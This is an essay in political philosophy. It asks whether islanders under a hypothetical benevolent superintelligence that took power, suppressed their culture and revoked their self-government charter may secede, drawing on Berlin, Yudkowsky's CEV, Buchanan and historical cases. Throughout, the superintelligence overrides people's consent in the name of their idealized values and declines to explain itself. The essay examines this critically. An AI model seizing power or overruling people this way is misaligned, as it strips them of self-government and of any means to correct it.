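In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, Isaiah Berlin explained how the appealing idea of freedom as being one's own master can turn into an excuse for coercion. People who have struggled with their impulses start to think of themselves as divided into a higher self that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey, and they come to see the higher self as the "real" one. Then someone declares that the real self is something larger than any individual, such as a church, a nation or a state. Whoever speaks for it can now force people to do things and claim to be setting them free.

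Berlin accepted that people sometimes resist what they would pursue if they were better informed, and that coercing them may benefit them and may even leave them freer. He objected to the further claim that, because the result is good for them, they have willed it and so nobody is coercing them. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* he called this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what a man would choose if he were something he is not as what he actually chooses. In a 1962 television interview, he allowed that governments may have to limit freedom for security or peace, or to stop some people from taking the freedom of others, but he insisted that limiting freedom is not the same thing as freedom.

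The islanders' ruler could tell them that it knows better, but it would then be admitting to coercion and would have to show that the benefit justifies it. It could instead tell them that they have really chosen to lose their schools, which would leave it nothing to justify. Only this second claim would rule out a grievance in advance, and it would also make protest useless, since the ruler could dismiss every objection as coming from the part of each islander that doesn't count.

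One reply is that the followers of Plato and Hegel whom Berlin criticized had no way to find out what anyone's real self wanted, whereas a superintelligence could predict it. The superintelligence would be better informed than they were, but predicting people's choices is not the same as letting them choose. A bank may know for certain that a customer will buy a house next spring, but it still can't sign the contract for her this autumn.

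Berlin's work gives the islanders less support against the takeover itself. He separated the question of who governs people from the question of how far the government interferes with them, and he thought a liberal-minded despot could leave people a great deal of freedom. If the superintelligence had taken power and then left the islanders alone, his argument about the real self would not apply to it, because it would have forced nothing on them in that self's name.

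### More than one idealized self

Suppose the ruler models an islander named Ana to find out what she would think of her religion if she knew everything about it. In one version, Ana reads the writings of the island's mystics as a young woman, learns about the priests' crooked land deals twenty years later, and becomes a devout reformer. In another, she learns about the land deals first, reads the mystics' writings as the work of swindlers, and becomes an atheist. Both versions end up knowing the same facts. If the order of learning can make that much difference, the ruler's question has no single answer, because what Ana would think depends on the procedure used to model her.

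The ruler therefore needs a reason to prefer one procedure. Even a procedure that could be neutral, such as giving Ana all the information there is, would not determine how much weight she should give loyalty when it conflicts with candour. A mind that could hold every fact would also be so unlike hers that it is unclear why its preferences should bind her.

The ruler can't simply rely on Ana's present views about how to reflect, because she trusts both prayer and doubt, which lead her in different directions, and she may be wrong about how to reflect, just as she may be wrong about anything else. Nor can the ruler use the procedure she would favour after idealization, because it would have to idealize her first to find out which one that is. Many bad procedures would also win her approval afterwards, including one that turned her into a fanatic who was grateful for the change.

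Idealized values can still be useful, because very different procedures for idealizing people may agree on some questions. Every plausible version of Ana wants clean drinking water and would be furious to learn that someone had hidden from her that her water contained arsenic. A careful ruler could act only where every way of idealizing her gives the same answer. Yudkowsky would allow something similar for humanity as a whole. He would let a system vary how far it extrapolates, and do the steps in two different orders, to see whether people's wishes come to agree. If they still don't, he wants the system to fail, on the grounds that humanity apparently doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

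By that standard, the ruler has a strong case on arsenic and a weak one on religion, where small differences in the procedure for idealizing values are likely to matter most. Its general reliability doesn't help, because it can reliably report what idealized values recommend only when they recommend something. If it picks one procedure anyway and reports the result as Ana's will, it has made the choice for her.

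Even if every procedure gave the same answer, Ana could reasonably reject it. Someone who learns that ten years at court would make her love flattery may take this as a reason to stay away. Ana can treat her predicted self as an adviser, often a very good one, without having to obey it.

### Yudkowsky's answers to dissenters

The defence from consent requires more than Yudkowsky claims for CEV, his plan for a superintelligence that acts on humanity's combined idealized wishes. He writes that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. If he disagreed with something it did, he might have missed its reasons, or he might be someone who would find fault with anything. The extrapolation might also be wrong, or his own idealized self might disagree with humanity's. He wants people to keep making their own decisions so that they can one day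 grow up and vote.

He also calls arguing with one's own extrapolated volition silly and even harmful, because it means inventing excuses to reject a good answer. The two remarks are consistent because CEV combines everyone's wishes, so a person can oppose what it does without opposing anything his own idealized self wants.

Yudkowsky guesses that people would be worse off if the system argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they would consult it when they should be working out their own philosophies. He wants it to "shut up and help". This might protect people's independence of mind, but remedial theorists expect a group to seek redress before it secedes, and the islanders could hardly seek it from a ruler that never explained why it had closed their schools.

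Yudkowsky's rule that Fred's considered refusal settles the matter applies only between humans. It rests on distrust of human predictions and motives, so it does not bind a ruler assumed to be benevolent and usually right. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred tells it to stop its insolence. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred by granting the wish and shooting him.

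The example is convincing, but it supports less than the ruler needs. A genie that refuses a deadly wish only withholds its own help, and Fred can still do whatever he could before he found the bottle. The superintelligence could likewise refuse to build equipment that would take the islanders' divers deeper. But its ban also stops them from doing what they can do with their own lungs. With secession, too, a ruler could respect a claim-right by not interfering and still refuse to help the islanders set up their new state.

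Yudkowsky concedes that CEV could coerce people. He imagines discovering that only 5 per cent of humanity, himself included, would hold purely libertarian philosophies on reflection, and that he has thrown away his one chance to free everybody, but he accepts that risk. When a libertarian correspondent objected, Yudkowsky asked whether he would want to be governed by a small minority's belief in an inalienable right. The correspondent answered that he wanted such a minority to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this would build one answer to a disputed moral question into the system from the start.

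That may be a good reason not to begin with the libertarian's rule, but it doesn't show that the people CEV coerces have agreed to it, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim they have. CEV would replace itself or shut down if the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole were against being governed by extrapolated wishes, but the islanders are a tiny part of humanity.

### Their own values or everybody's

Discussions of benevolent AI often conflate two reasons for overruling a group. A ruler that overrules the islanders because of what they themselves would want on reflection is a paternalist, and it can at least tell them that they would agree. If it instead acts on what humanity would want on reflection, it is enforcing majority rule over a minority, even if the majority is hypothetical. It can then claim only that most people would agree, since the islanders' idealized selves may be in the minority.

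The island's ruler follows the islanders' own idealized values, but a ruler built on CEV proper would follow those of all humanity. The two million islanders are 0.025 per cent of the world's eight billion people, so if CEV simply counted heads, their wishes would have almost no effect on the result.

CEV also takes account of how strong and how clear people's wishes are. Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, but the simplest would multiply the number of people who hold a wish by its average strength. In his own example, where a strong preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak one among 60 per cent, the minority's wish would have to be more than six times as strong. The islanders' position is much harder:

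| Who wants the opposite | Number of people | Strength each islander's wish needs, compared with one opponent's, to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else alive | 7.998 billion | 3,999 times |
| 60 per cent of humanity | 4.8 billion | 2,400 times |
| 1 per cent of humanity | 80 million | 40 times |
| An equal number of outsiders | 2 million | Equal |

The bottom rows may be more realistic than the top one, since most people have no opinion about what happens in a temple on a distant island. Arbital similarly argues that hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to make one happen, which favours people who only want the ruler to leave their schools open. Other small peoples might want the same protection. If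 5 per cent of humanity shared the islanders' wish and everyone else opposed it, each supporter would have to care only nineteen times as much as each opponent.

The weighting would not protect the islanders if outsiders did care. Suppose that four billion people came to think, on reflection, that the island's schools taught girls to be servile. Even if each of them cared only mildly, each islander would have to care two thousand times as much to outweigh them. The weighting would also not protect the islanders if their attachment weakened under extrapolation. An islander who would die for the temple today adds nothing to its defence if her idealized self would not care about it. And the weighting might not last, because Yudkowsky made it provisional. He worried that a requirement to compromise would make it too hard to replace bad rules with better ones, so he thought a sufficiently strong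 majority might need to be able to rewrite the system entirely.

The system could give small groups more bargaining power through a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Arbital discusses. Representatives of different views negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw, which Yudkowsky accepted in a note added in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the expected value to everyone else of letting the talks fail is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99 per cent would give up almost everything to avoid it.

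A rule that lets the islanders protect themselves by threatening others would therefore let the cruellest minorities threaten others too. The islanders don't need such a rule, because a veto limited to each people's own affairs would protect them without giving a hostile group anything to threaten outsiders with. This is roughly what the libertarian correspondent was asking for, applied to groups, and roughly what the islanders had under their charter.

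What looks like paternalism can be majority rule on the island too, because the islanders can differ in their idealized values. Suppose that on full reflection 95 per cent of them would give up their religion and 5 per cent, or 100,000 people, would keep it. When the ruler closes the temple in the name of the islanders' idealized values, it is paternalistic toward the majority, but it imposes other people's values on the 100,000, who haven't consented even hypothetically.

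### If their idealized selves would choose to leave

The islanders' idealized values, which the ruler has so far used to justify keeping them, might instead favour independence. If the islanders want to leave now and would still want to on full reflection, a ruler that follows their idealized values has no paternalist reason to stop them. By its own standard it should let them go, and they can then leave by agreement without proving a grievance. It might still refuse because the rest of humanity would prefer them to stay. Buchanan would still ask what injustice the islanders had suffered, since on his theory even a wise people's wish to leave does not give them a right to go. But the ruler could no longer answer their complaints by claiming that they would approve of its rule.

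In the opposite case, the islanders are content inside the larger state, but their idealized selves would choose independence. A ruler that treated idealized agreement as consent could expel them over their objections and record this as a voluntary secession. Hardly anyone would accept that description. But if idealized agreement isn't consent in this case, it also isn't consent when it favors staying.

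The ruler's case is strongest if the islanders want to leave but would choose to stay on full reflection. Even then, to follow their idealized values, it has to consider whether their idealized selves would want that choice imposed on them. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who is away from the office and would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. The islanders' idealized selves might similarly think that staying is best and still want the living islanders to decide, even if they choose wrongly. Yudkowsky's scheme allows for this, because it includes only those desires that people would want it to include.

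### Being glad afterwards

A ruler might act in the hope that the islanders will actually agree later. The closest real comparison is involuntary psychiatric admission, where researchers can later ask patients what they think of having been admitted.

For a study of this kind to be useful, researchers would have to interview patients soon after admission, ask them months later whether admitting them had been right, and count those who dropped out. They should also ask more than once, because a patient who is grateful on leaving hospital may feel differently a year later.

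Drop-out can leave a lot of room for error. If researchers interview 1,000 patients at the start, reach only 700 three months later, and find that 60 per cent of those 700 approve, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 42 per cent, if everyone who dropped out disapproved, to 72 per cent, if they all approved. Patients who are angry with a hospital may well be less willing to talk to researchers.

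Even a high rate of approval among patients would be limited evidence that the islanders would come to approve of their ruler's paternalism, because hospitals work in conditions that favour paternalism. A hospital admission is usually short, responds to a crisis, and is meant to restore the patient's own judgment. The islanders are not ill, and their ruler does not plan to give up control over them. Even if 70 per cent of them eventually approved of its rule, the other 600,000 would still think it had been wrong.

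Later approval doesn't settle whether the act was right either. Enoch imagines that his Christian Scientist wakes up perfectly happy to have had the transfusion, perhaps because under her faith it is forbidden to accept one but not bad to have had one. He still thinks the doctor did something more troubling to her than to the man who feared needles.

Approval is weakest as evidence when the intervention produces it. Suppose the ruler closes the island's schools, and thirty years later 95 per cent of the adults who grew up without them are glad. Suppose also that if the schools had stayed open, 95 per cent would have been glad of that. Approval was equally likely either way, so it is no evidence that either policy was better. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people have shaped to fit their circumstances. Enoch discusses them in *False Consciousness for Liberals,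 Part I* (2020) as part of a wider puzzle, that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious.

A psychiatric patient's approval means something partly because the patient could have withheld it. A hospital can't make everyone grateful, but a superintelligence might be able to. The closer its approval rate came to 100 per cent, the less anyone could learn from it.

The superintelligence could get better evidence by ending the intervention and letting people who have lived both ways choose between them. It might lift the diving ban after two years and see how many of the former divers dive again. It could not run the same test on the language once the last fluent speakers had died.

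## Suppressing a culture for its members' own good

The islanders may resent (b), the suppression of the schools and rites that pass on their language and religion, more than anything else the ruler has done. Destroying a people's culture might be an injustice in itself, and could then justify secession even if the ruler violated nobody's individual rights. Or it might be an injustice only because of what it does to particular parents, teachers and believers. Buchanan started out close to the first view and moved towards the second.

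### Buchanan's five conditions

His 1991 book *Secession* examined a dozen arguments for a right to secede, and one of them was that a group may leave to save its culture. Tomasi, in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, a review of the book, lists the conditions Buchanan set:

1. The culture is genuinely in danger.
2. Less drastic measures, such as special rights for the group inside the state, would not save it.
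3. The culture meets minimum standards of justice, as a Nazi culture would not.
4. The group does not want independence in order to set up an illiberal state, one that denies people basic civil and political rights and the freedom to leave.
5. Neither the state nor any third party has a valid claim to the territory.

None of these conditions requires the state to have done anything wrong. A language might be dying because young people prefer songs and films in a bigger one, and its speakers could still meet all five. But Buchanan thought the argument would rarely justify secession, and the fifth condition helps explain why, since most states have some valid claim to the land they govern. Gauthier (1994), in *Breaking Up*, notes that Buchanan lets the state waive its claim, so a group may leave to preserve its culture if both sides consent. But a group whose state consents hardly needs a cultural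 argument. If the state refuses, the group has to show that the state's claim is invalid, and on a remedial theory a state loses a valid claim by committing grave injustice. So the cultural argument seems to justify leaving an unwilling state only if that state has committed such an injustice.

The island's culture is in danger, the ruler refuses to reopen the schools, and nothing suggests that the islanders' way of life is unjust or that they plan a tyranny. But whether the ruler has a valid claim to the territory depends on whether closing the schools was a grave injustice, which is what the islanders were trying to establish.

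In *Les conditions de la sécession*, Buchanan (1992) wrote that the cultural argument was the only one in his book that had seemed to fit Quebec. He had since become convinced that many of Quebec's secessionists, and perhaps most, wanted to control how their culture developed, not save it from destruction. He considered the need to save a culture a much stronger ground for secession. If every group that wanted full control over its culture could secede, he thought, the result would be as chaotic as giving every ethnic group a state. The islanders have the stronger ground, because they are asking for their schools to exist at all.

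Freeman (1999), in *The right to self-determination in international politics*, gives four reasons why Buchanan attached little value to preserving cultures: cultures change anyway, liberals should value states that contain several of them, secession to preserve cultures could divide states without end, and such secessions tend to lead to serious human rights violations. These are good reasons to stop a group from breaking up a state because its culture is fading. They are much weaker as excuses for a state that attacks a culture, and the second reason counts against the islanders' ruler, which is turning a state with two cultures into a state with one.

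Buchanan's later list of grounds for secession omits culture. As Seymour explains, Buchanan still thinks that cultures matter because individuals value them, and that this entitles cultural groups to protection but not to a state. In *Federalism, Secession, and the Morality of Inclusion* (1995), Buchanan separated minority cultural rights from rights of self-government. Cultural rights include wearing traditional dress, performing rituals and receiving state support for teaching a language. Self-government adds powers over such things as land and taxes. Neither kind of right implies a right to secede. On this view, a group whose culture is threatened has a claim to protection, and it may have a ground for secession if the state's treatment of the culture is itself a serious injustice.

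According to *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination*, he also argued that if nations could secede simply because they were nations, a state afraid of breaking up would have a motive to dismantle the institutions that keep a national culture alive. The paper replies that a state has no right to do this, and that the blame lies with those who act on the motive. In any case, the argument does not apply to a right that a group acquires only when the state suppresses its culture.

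### Gauthier and Kymlicka

Gauthier thought Buchanan qualified the right to secede too heavily. Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, groups Gauthier with choice theorists such as Wellman, though Gauthier starts from a right to associate, or stop associating, by consent. On his view, the islanders would not have to prove that their culture was in danger or worth saving, as long as leaving did not enrich them at other people's expense.

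Gauthier's approach does not require the islanders to prove a grievance. This is an advantage under a superintelligence, which could probably argue very well that their culture was only changing, as cultures do. But the approach would also help islanders who cared nothing for their language and wanted lower taxes, and because it does without grievances, it cannot show that suppressing a culture is a grievance.

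The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka explains better why losing a culture might wrong its members. In Webb's summary, Kymlicka thinks that people can lead good lives only if they live by their own beliefs about what is valuable and are free to question and revise those beliefs. Both require a range of options, which people find in the culture they grew up in, which he calls a societal culture. An island girl can hope to become a temple singer because there are temples, songs and listeners who understand the words. If the ruler closes the temples, she can no longer become one, even if no law forbids her to sing.

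Kymlicka also argues that a state cannot be neutral between cultures, because it has to run its courts, offices and schools in some language, which gives the majority an advantage. He would therefore give national minorities some self-government and special representation. His view on secession is less clear. Webb says that Kymlicka stops short of granting minorities independence, while Lee (2024), in *Cultural Nationalism and Just Secession*, says that Kymlicka sees nothing wrong with letting them form their own states. Both could be right, since Kymlicka could accept a minority leaving by agreement without thinking that it has a unilateral right to secede.

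Jeremy Waldron objected in 1992 that people need options, but not all from one culture, and that many people live well on pieces of several. The superintelligence could add that mainland culture offers far more options than the island does. This is a poor answer to a priest of sixty, who cannot exchange his life's work for a career in film, but a better one for a child of four, who could grow up in mainland culture and find its options just as meaningful. Kymlicka's argument therefore gives stronger protection to people already formed by a culture than to the culture itself. But those people include parents, and bringing up children in their own language and faith is one of the options they would lose.

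Lee argues that a group's interest in its culture gives it authority over cultural matters but not over everything else a state does, just as a person's interest in running her own life gives her authority over her own affairs but not her neighbour's. The islanders could claim control of their schools and temples on this basis, but they would need some other reason to claim the harbour and the tax office.

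### What the law protects

International law mostly treats culture as something that individuals have a right to enjoy together. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids states to deny members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities the right, in community with one another, to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained in 1994 that this right is different from a people's right to self-determination and does not threaten a state's borders.

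Under Article 18 of the covenant, a state may restrict religious practice only by law, and only where necessary to protect public safety, order, health or morals, or the rights of other people. The covenant lets governments suspend many rights in an emergency, including those in Article 27, but never freedom of religion. If the rights that can never be suspended are more basic than the others, closing the islanders' temples is more serious than closing their language schools.

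The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) goes further. Article 8 gives indigenous peoples and individuals a right "not to be subjected to forced assimilation or destruction of their culture", with no exception for assimilation meant to do them good. But the declaration is not a treaty, the islanders might not count as indigenous, and under Article 46, nothing in the text authorises the break-up of a state. Lawyers can therefore call forced assimilation a grave wrong without treating it as a ground for secession. A remedial theorist can go beyond the law, because the theory depends on how serious the violated right is.

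### Canada's residential schools

From the 1880s to the 1990s, the Canadian government funded residential schools, most of them run by churches, to raise Indigenous children away from their families. At least 150,000 children attended. Staff commonly punished them for speaking their own languages. Officials and missionaries presented the schools as a kindness that would teach the children English or French, a trade and Christianity.

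Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission gathered statements from more than 6,000 people and concluded in 2015 that the residential schools for Indigenous children were part of a policy of cultural genocide. It documented about 3,200 deaths among their pupils. The government had been warned of the danger in 1907, when its medical officer Peter Bryce surveyed 15 schools and reported that 24 per cent of all the pupils who had attended them were dead. Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologised in 2008 and said that the policy of assimilation had been wrong.

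A benevolent and competent ruler would have listened to Bryce, treated the tuberculosis, heated the dormitories and dismissed the teachers who beat and molested children. The comparison with the islanders' ruler fails on all these points, which include the worst of what happened.

Even if every child had left school healthy and well taught, many would still have been unable to talk to their grandparents. The commission used "cultural genocide" to mean the destruction of the structures and practices that let a group continue as a group. Its examples included banning languages, forbidding spiritual practices and breaking up families so that parents could not pass on their values. A kind and efficient school system could do all of this. It is hard to learn from Canada how grave this would be without the deaths and the abuse, because the survivors who described losing their language had usually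 suffered in other ways as well.

The schools are better evidence about claims of benevolence. The people in charge could claim to be helping as long as nobody with power over them listened to the families, and the islanders have no way to make their ruler listen either. The commission's 94 recommendations covered matters such as child welfare, education, language rights and the law, but did not include secession.

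### Greenland

Denmark's modernization of Greenland resembles the island more closely, because it brought great benefits. Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953, when it became part of the Danish state. Over the following decades Denmark built hospitals, schools and housing and sharply reduced deaths from tuberculosis. It also moved people from small settlements into towns and expanded the use of Danish in schools. In 1951 it had taken 22 Greenlandic children to Denmark to turn them into a Danish-speaking elite. Denmark apologised for that experiment in 2020.

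As health improved in Greenland, Danish officials decided that the population was growing too fast. From 1966 doctors fitted intrauterine contraceptive devices in about 4,500 women and girls, roughly half of those who could have children. Many had not consented, and some did not know what the doctor had done. An independent inquiry published in September 2025 recorded the accounts of more than 350 women, some of whom had been 12 or younger at the time. Many described pain and infections, and some had never been able to have children. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in writing in August 2025 and in person in Nuuk the following month.

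The contraception campaign is in one way worse than (b). It violated women's bodies, which breaches basic rights even if the only basic right is bodily security, whereas the islanders' ruler has hurt nobody physically. The campaign is also a doubtful example of benevolence, because officials wanted to limit the cost of a growing population. The Danish-language schooling and the removal of the 22 children are closer to what the ruler did.

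A woman whose device caused no symptoms could still complain that nobody had asked her, even though the doctor fitted it in a new hospital. A defender of the superintelligence could attribute the Danish failures to ignorance, since a wiser ruler would have foreseen the infections and the children's misery, but that foresight would not resolve her complaint.

The campaign has become part of the argument over independence. In December 2024 Múte Egede, then Greenland's prime minister, called it genocide. A poll the next month found that 56 per cent of Greenlanders would vote for independence and 28 per cent against. Past injustices alone probably don't explain that majority, because Greenlanders also argue about fishing, mining, American ambitions and the Danish grant that pays for about half of their government's spending. Nor do they need to prove a grievance to leave, since a 2009 Danish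 law recognises them as a people and allows them to become independent through negotiation, a referendum and the Danish parliament's consent. Because that would be secession by agreement, Greenland's example cannot settle whether such wrongs would justify leaving a state that refused.

### Force, neglect and persuasion

The ruler might have "closed" the island's schools and temples in several ways. Suppose first that it used force, by locking the temples, forbidding anyone to teach the religion and sending every child to a mainland school. It would then be violating the religious freedom of most of two million people until it changed its policy. Rawls's short list of human rights includes this freedom, and the covenant does not let governments suspend it even in war. Only someone who thinks that basic rights protect only bodily security could deny that this is a large-scale violation of them.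 So (b) is a grievance if the ruler carries it out by force. The islanders can reach this conclusion from their rights as individuals, without showing that a culture has rights of its own.

They would have a weaker case if the ruler left religion alone and only required schools to teach in the mainland's language. French governments did this to Breton speakers from the 1880s, and teachers punished children who spoke Breton at school. That was unjust, but few people would say that it alone entitled Brittany to secede. Families could still speak Breton at home and in church, and a government could have corrected the injustice by changing the curriculum.

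The ruler might instead stop paying for the island's schools and festivals, leaving the islanders free to fund them themselves. Buchanan counts state support for teaching a minority's language among its cultural rights, and Kymlicka would point out that every government office still operates in the mainland's language. These are good arguments for restoring the money, but losing a subsidy is not comparable to having a temple locked, provided that the islanders really can keep their schools going. If the superintelligence controls all the buildings, wages and printing presses, they can't, and withdrawing support has the same effect as closing the schools.

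A culture can also fade because its members lose interest. Suppose the ruler opens excellent mainland schools beside the island's own, tells parents honestly what each offers and lets them choose. If 70 per cent of speakers in each generation pass the language on, only about a third of the islanders will speak it after three generations, even though nobody forced them to give it up. The case would be different if the ruler secretly manipulated the parents' choices.

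Tomasi asks how anyone could tell a culture in real danger from one that is merely changing. In 1989 Kymlicka drew a related distinction between a culture's existence and its character at a given time. In the 1960s many people in Quebec gave up the Catholic habits that had defined French Canadian life, but they kept speaking French and maintained a French-speaking society. The islanders might likewise abandon their religion and remain a people. If they also abandoned their language, they might eventually have no separate culture.

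Under Buchanan's 1991 argument, the remaining speakers might have been justified in seceding at that point, if they met his other conditions. But secession would do little for them, because the neighbours who are letting the language die would also be citizens of the new state, and its government could save the language only by making their children learn it. When a ruler has forcibly closed the schools, however, independence would let parents who want the schools reopen them. This difference is a good reason to treat the suppression of a culture as a possible ground for secession and its decline as a misfortune.

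### When the practice harms children or dissenters

Suppose the island's religion includes a rite in which priests cut deep scars into the faces of eight-year-olds, and that villagers drive out any family that refuses. A ban on this rite would not be paternalism towards the adults, because it would protect other people from them. The covenant lets states restrict religious practice for that purpose.

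The ruler could ban the rite and protect families who refuse it while leaving the schools, the language and the other ceremonies alone. Buchanan's third condition excludes cultures that fall below minimum standards of justice, but it would be a mistake to condemn a whole culture for one practice. Nineteenth-century Britain sent small boys up chimneys, and Parliament eventually banned the practice without suppressing the rest of British culture. Some islanders may reply that their religion is nothing without the scars. The ban would be a terrible loss for them, but freedom of religion does not give them a right to cut children's faces.

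A ruler that objects to the upbringing itself is harder to answer. It might say that the island's schools injure nobody but leave children fit for only one way of life. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had not considered what the children wanted. Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before children are old enough to make them. The ruler could protect that right by requiring the island's schools to teach science, the mainland's language and something about other religions, and by letting older pupils transfer. Closing the schools goes much further than the right requires, and it closes off the island's own way of life to the children.

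Canadian officials also claimed to be rescuing children from their parents, so a ruler that overrides parents should have to point to a definite injury that anyone can see, such as a scar. The islanders cannot check a superintelligence's forecast that their children would flourish more elsewhere.

Adult dissenters also have rights in their own culture. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman in Canada, lost her legal status as an Indian when she married a non-Indian man in 1970. After the marriage ended, the law barred her from living on her reserve. Canada argued that it needed such rules to protect Indigenous communities. In 1981 the Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated her rights under Article 27. By the same reasoning, an islander who marries an outsider or refuses the scars has a claim to keep living among her people and speaking her language.

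If the island seceded, its children and dissenters would lose the ruler's protection. Buchanan's fourth condition was meant for cases like this, but it is demanding. Webb observes that many secessionist movements are more traditional than liberal, so a right reserved for groups with liberal values would help few of them. One could relax the condition for communities that let unhappy members leave, but an eight-year-old cannot realistically do so. The islanders might therefore have a real grievance over their schools and still weaken their claim to independence by planning to revive the scarring. They could meet this objection by agreeing to keep the ban and allow outside inspections.

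## Breaking a promise of self-government for benevolent reasons

To prove that closing their schools was a grievance, the islanders have to establish what rights they have to a religion and a language, and the ruler can dispute every step. Grievance (c), the revocation of their charter, is easier to prove. The ruler confirmed that they would govern their own schooling, worship and local law, and it now governs all three, as anyone can see by comparing the charter with the present law. The islanders don't have to show that their children are worse taught or their courts less fair, so a benevolent ruler's best defence, that its schools are good and its courts fair, doesn't answer this grievance.

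### Why a broken promise might cost a state its land

Buchanan added breach of an autonomy agreement to his list late, but it fits the rest of his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on secession explains that remedial theorists offer national minorities self-government in place of secession. But a people that gives up its demand for independence in return for its own parliament has made a bad bargain if the state can later abolish the parliament and keep the land. If the state can lose the territory by breaking the agreement, it has a reason to keep its promise, and the people have a reason to accept the agreement.

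Buchanan requires the breach to be persistent, which leaves open how serious it must be. A ministry that pays a province's grant three months late has broken an agreement, but that wouldn't justify secession. It seems sensible to ask how much self-government the breach removes and whether the state continues after the province objects. By both tests, permanently taking over the province's courts and police is a serious breach, even if the takeover is completed in an afternoon, whereas overstepping and then withdrawing after losing in court is not.

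A government can usually break a promise, such as one to build a bridge, without losing its claim to the province affected. Breaking a promise of self-government may be more serious because people already have a claim to govern themselves, which the agreement only recognises. Seymour thinks nations do have such a claim, a right to internal self-determination that exists before any state grants it. On Buchanan's theory, as Seymour describes it, an autonomy agreement creates a special right, like a clause in a contract. A state that never agreed to self-government therefore doesn't owe it to anyone, unless it has first denied people basic cultural rights, such as the right to hold their own ceremonies.

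Suppose a second island has the same language, religion and council but no charter, because it has always governed itself by custom. The ruler abolishes both councils. Only the first island can complain of a breach, though both have lost the same thing. Seymour would say that the ruler wronged both. He proposes his right as an addition to Buchanan's list and doesn't argue that the breach ground depends on it, but one might go further and conclude from the two islands that the promise matters mainly because of what the ruler promised.

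Buchanan could reply that a people often gives something up in exchange for an autonomy agreement, by disarming or by dropping a claim to independence, and that a state which breaks the agreement keeps the benefit of that concession. This would make the breach worse than a cancelled bridge without assuming any prior right. The reply is weaker for a charter that a state simply granted, as the island's was. But the islanders may have accepted the superintelligence's takeover quietly because it confirmed the charter, in which case they also gave something up in exchange.

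Seymour's alternative would, oddly, not protect Kosovo's Albanians, the best-known case, whereas Buchanan's breach ground does. Seymour reserves his prior right for groups that see themselves as nations, and he classes Kosovo's Albanians as an extension of the neighboring nation, entitled to their own schools and hospitals but not normally to self-government.

### Kosovo, Eritrea and Finland

Kosovo was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia. The Yugoslav constitution of 1974 gave it its own assembly, courts and police. In March 1989, with armoured vehicles outside the building, the assembly voted for amendments that returned control of the police and courts to Serbia. More than twenty people died in the protests that followed. Serbia dissolved the assembly in 1990. Siroky and Cuffe (2015), in *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism*, date the formal revocation of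 Kosovo's autonomy to that year and report that the changes also abolished its public media, put its state companies under Belgrade's control and ended teaching in Albanian at Pristina University. Tens of thousands of Albanians lost their jobs.

For several years most Albanians followed Ibrahim Rugova, who favoured peaceful resistance. Support then moved to the Kosovo Liberation Army, a guerrilla force. During the war of 1998–99, Serbian and Yugoslav forces killed thousands of Albanians and drove more than 800,000 out of the province. By the time Kosovo declared independence in 2008, its people could cite large-scale violations of basic rights as well as a broken promise. Even in 1990 the breach had come with killings and mass dismissals, so we cannot tell from Kosovo what a breach alone would justify.

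Eritrea's case has a similar difficulty. In 1950 the UN General Assembly decided that this former Italian colony should become a self-governing unit in a federation with Ethiopia. From 1952 it had its own constitution, assembly, flag and official languages. Emperor Haile Selassie's government then gradually dismantled the federation. It suppressed parties and newspapers, replaced Tigrinya and Arabic with Amharic, and removed the flag. Police shot strikers in 1958. In November 1962 the assembly accepted the end of the federation under heavy pressure, and Eritrea became an ordinary province. An armed revolt had begun the year before, and the war lasted until 1991. Many Eritreans had never wanted to join Ethiopia, so the end of the federation was close to an annexation as well as a broken promise.

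Finland is closer to a case of a broken promise alone. Tsar Alexander I promised in 1809 to respect its laws and religion, and his successors, including Nicholas II, renewed the promise. In 1899 Nicholas announced that he could legislate for Finland without its parliament's consent. More than half a million people, out of fewer than three million, signed a petition against this, but he refused to receive it. Censorship, conscription and the exile of opponents followed, but no massacres. If the Finns already had a ground for leaving, the broken promise was most of it. Secession may not yet have been the last resort, since Nicholas backed down for a time after a general strike in 1905.

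### What groups do when they lose autonomy

These cases might be unusual, but two statistical studies found that groups that lose autonomy are more likely to want to leave. Siroky and Cuffe followed 324 ethnic groups in about 100 countries, recording every five years from 1960 to 2000 whether each had a sustained separatist movement. Earlier researchers had mostly compared groups that had autonomy with groups that didn't, but Siroky and Cuffe also separated the groups that had lost autonomy from those that had never had it.

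Groups that had lost autonomy were 75 per cent more likely to be separatist than groups that still had it. Groups that still had it were almost twice as likely to be separatist as groups that had never had it. After adjusting for wealth, oil, type of government, foreign support and several other factors, Siroky and Cuffe estimated that losing autonomy rather than keeping it multiplied the odds of separatism by between six and seven, though odds exaggerate the difference in probability when an outcome is common. They suggest that losing autonomy makes people resentful and makes the state's next offer hard to believe, and that the leaders and organisations that developed under self-rule are still there to lead a movement.

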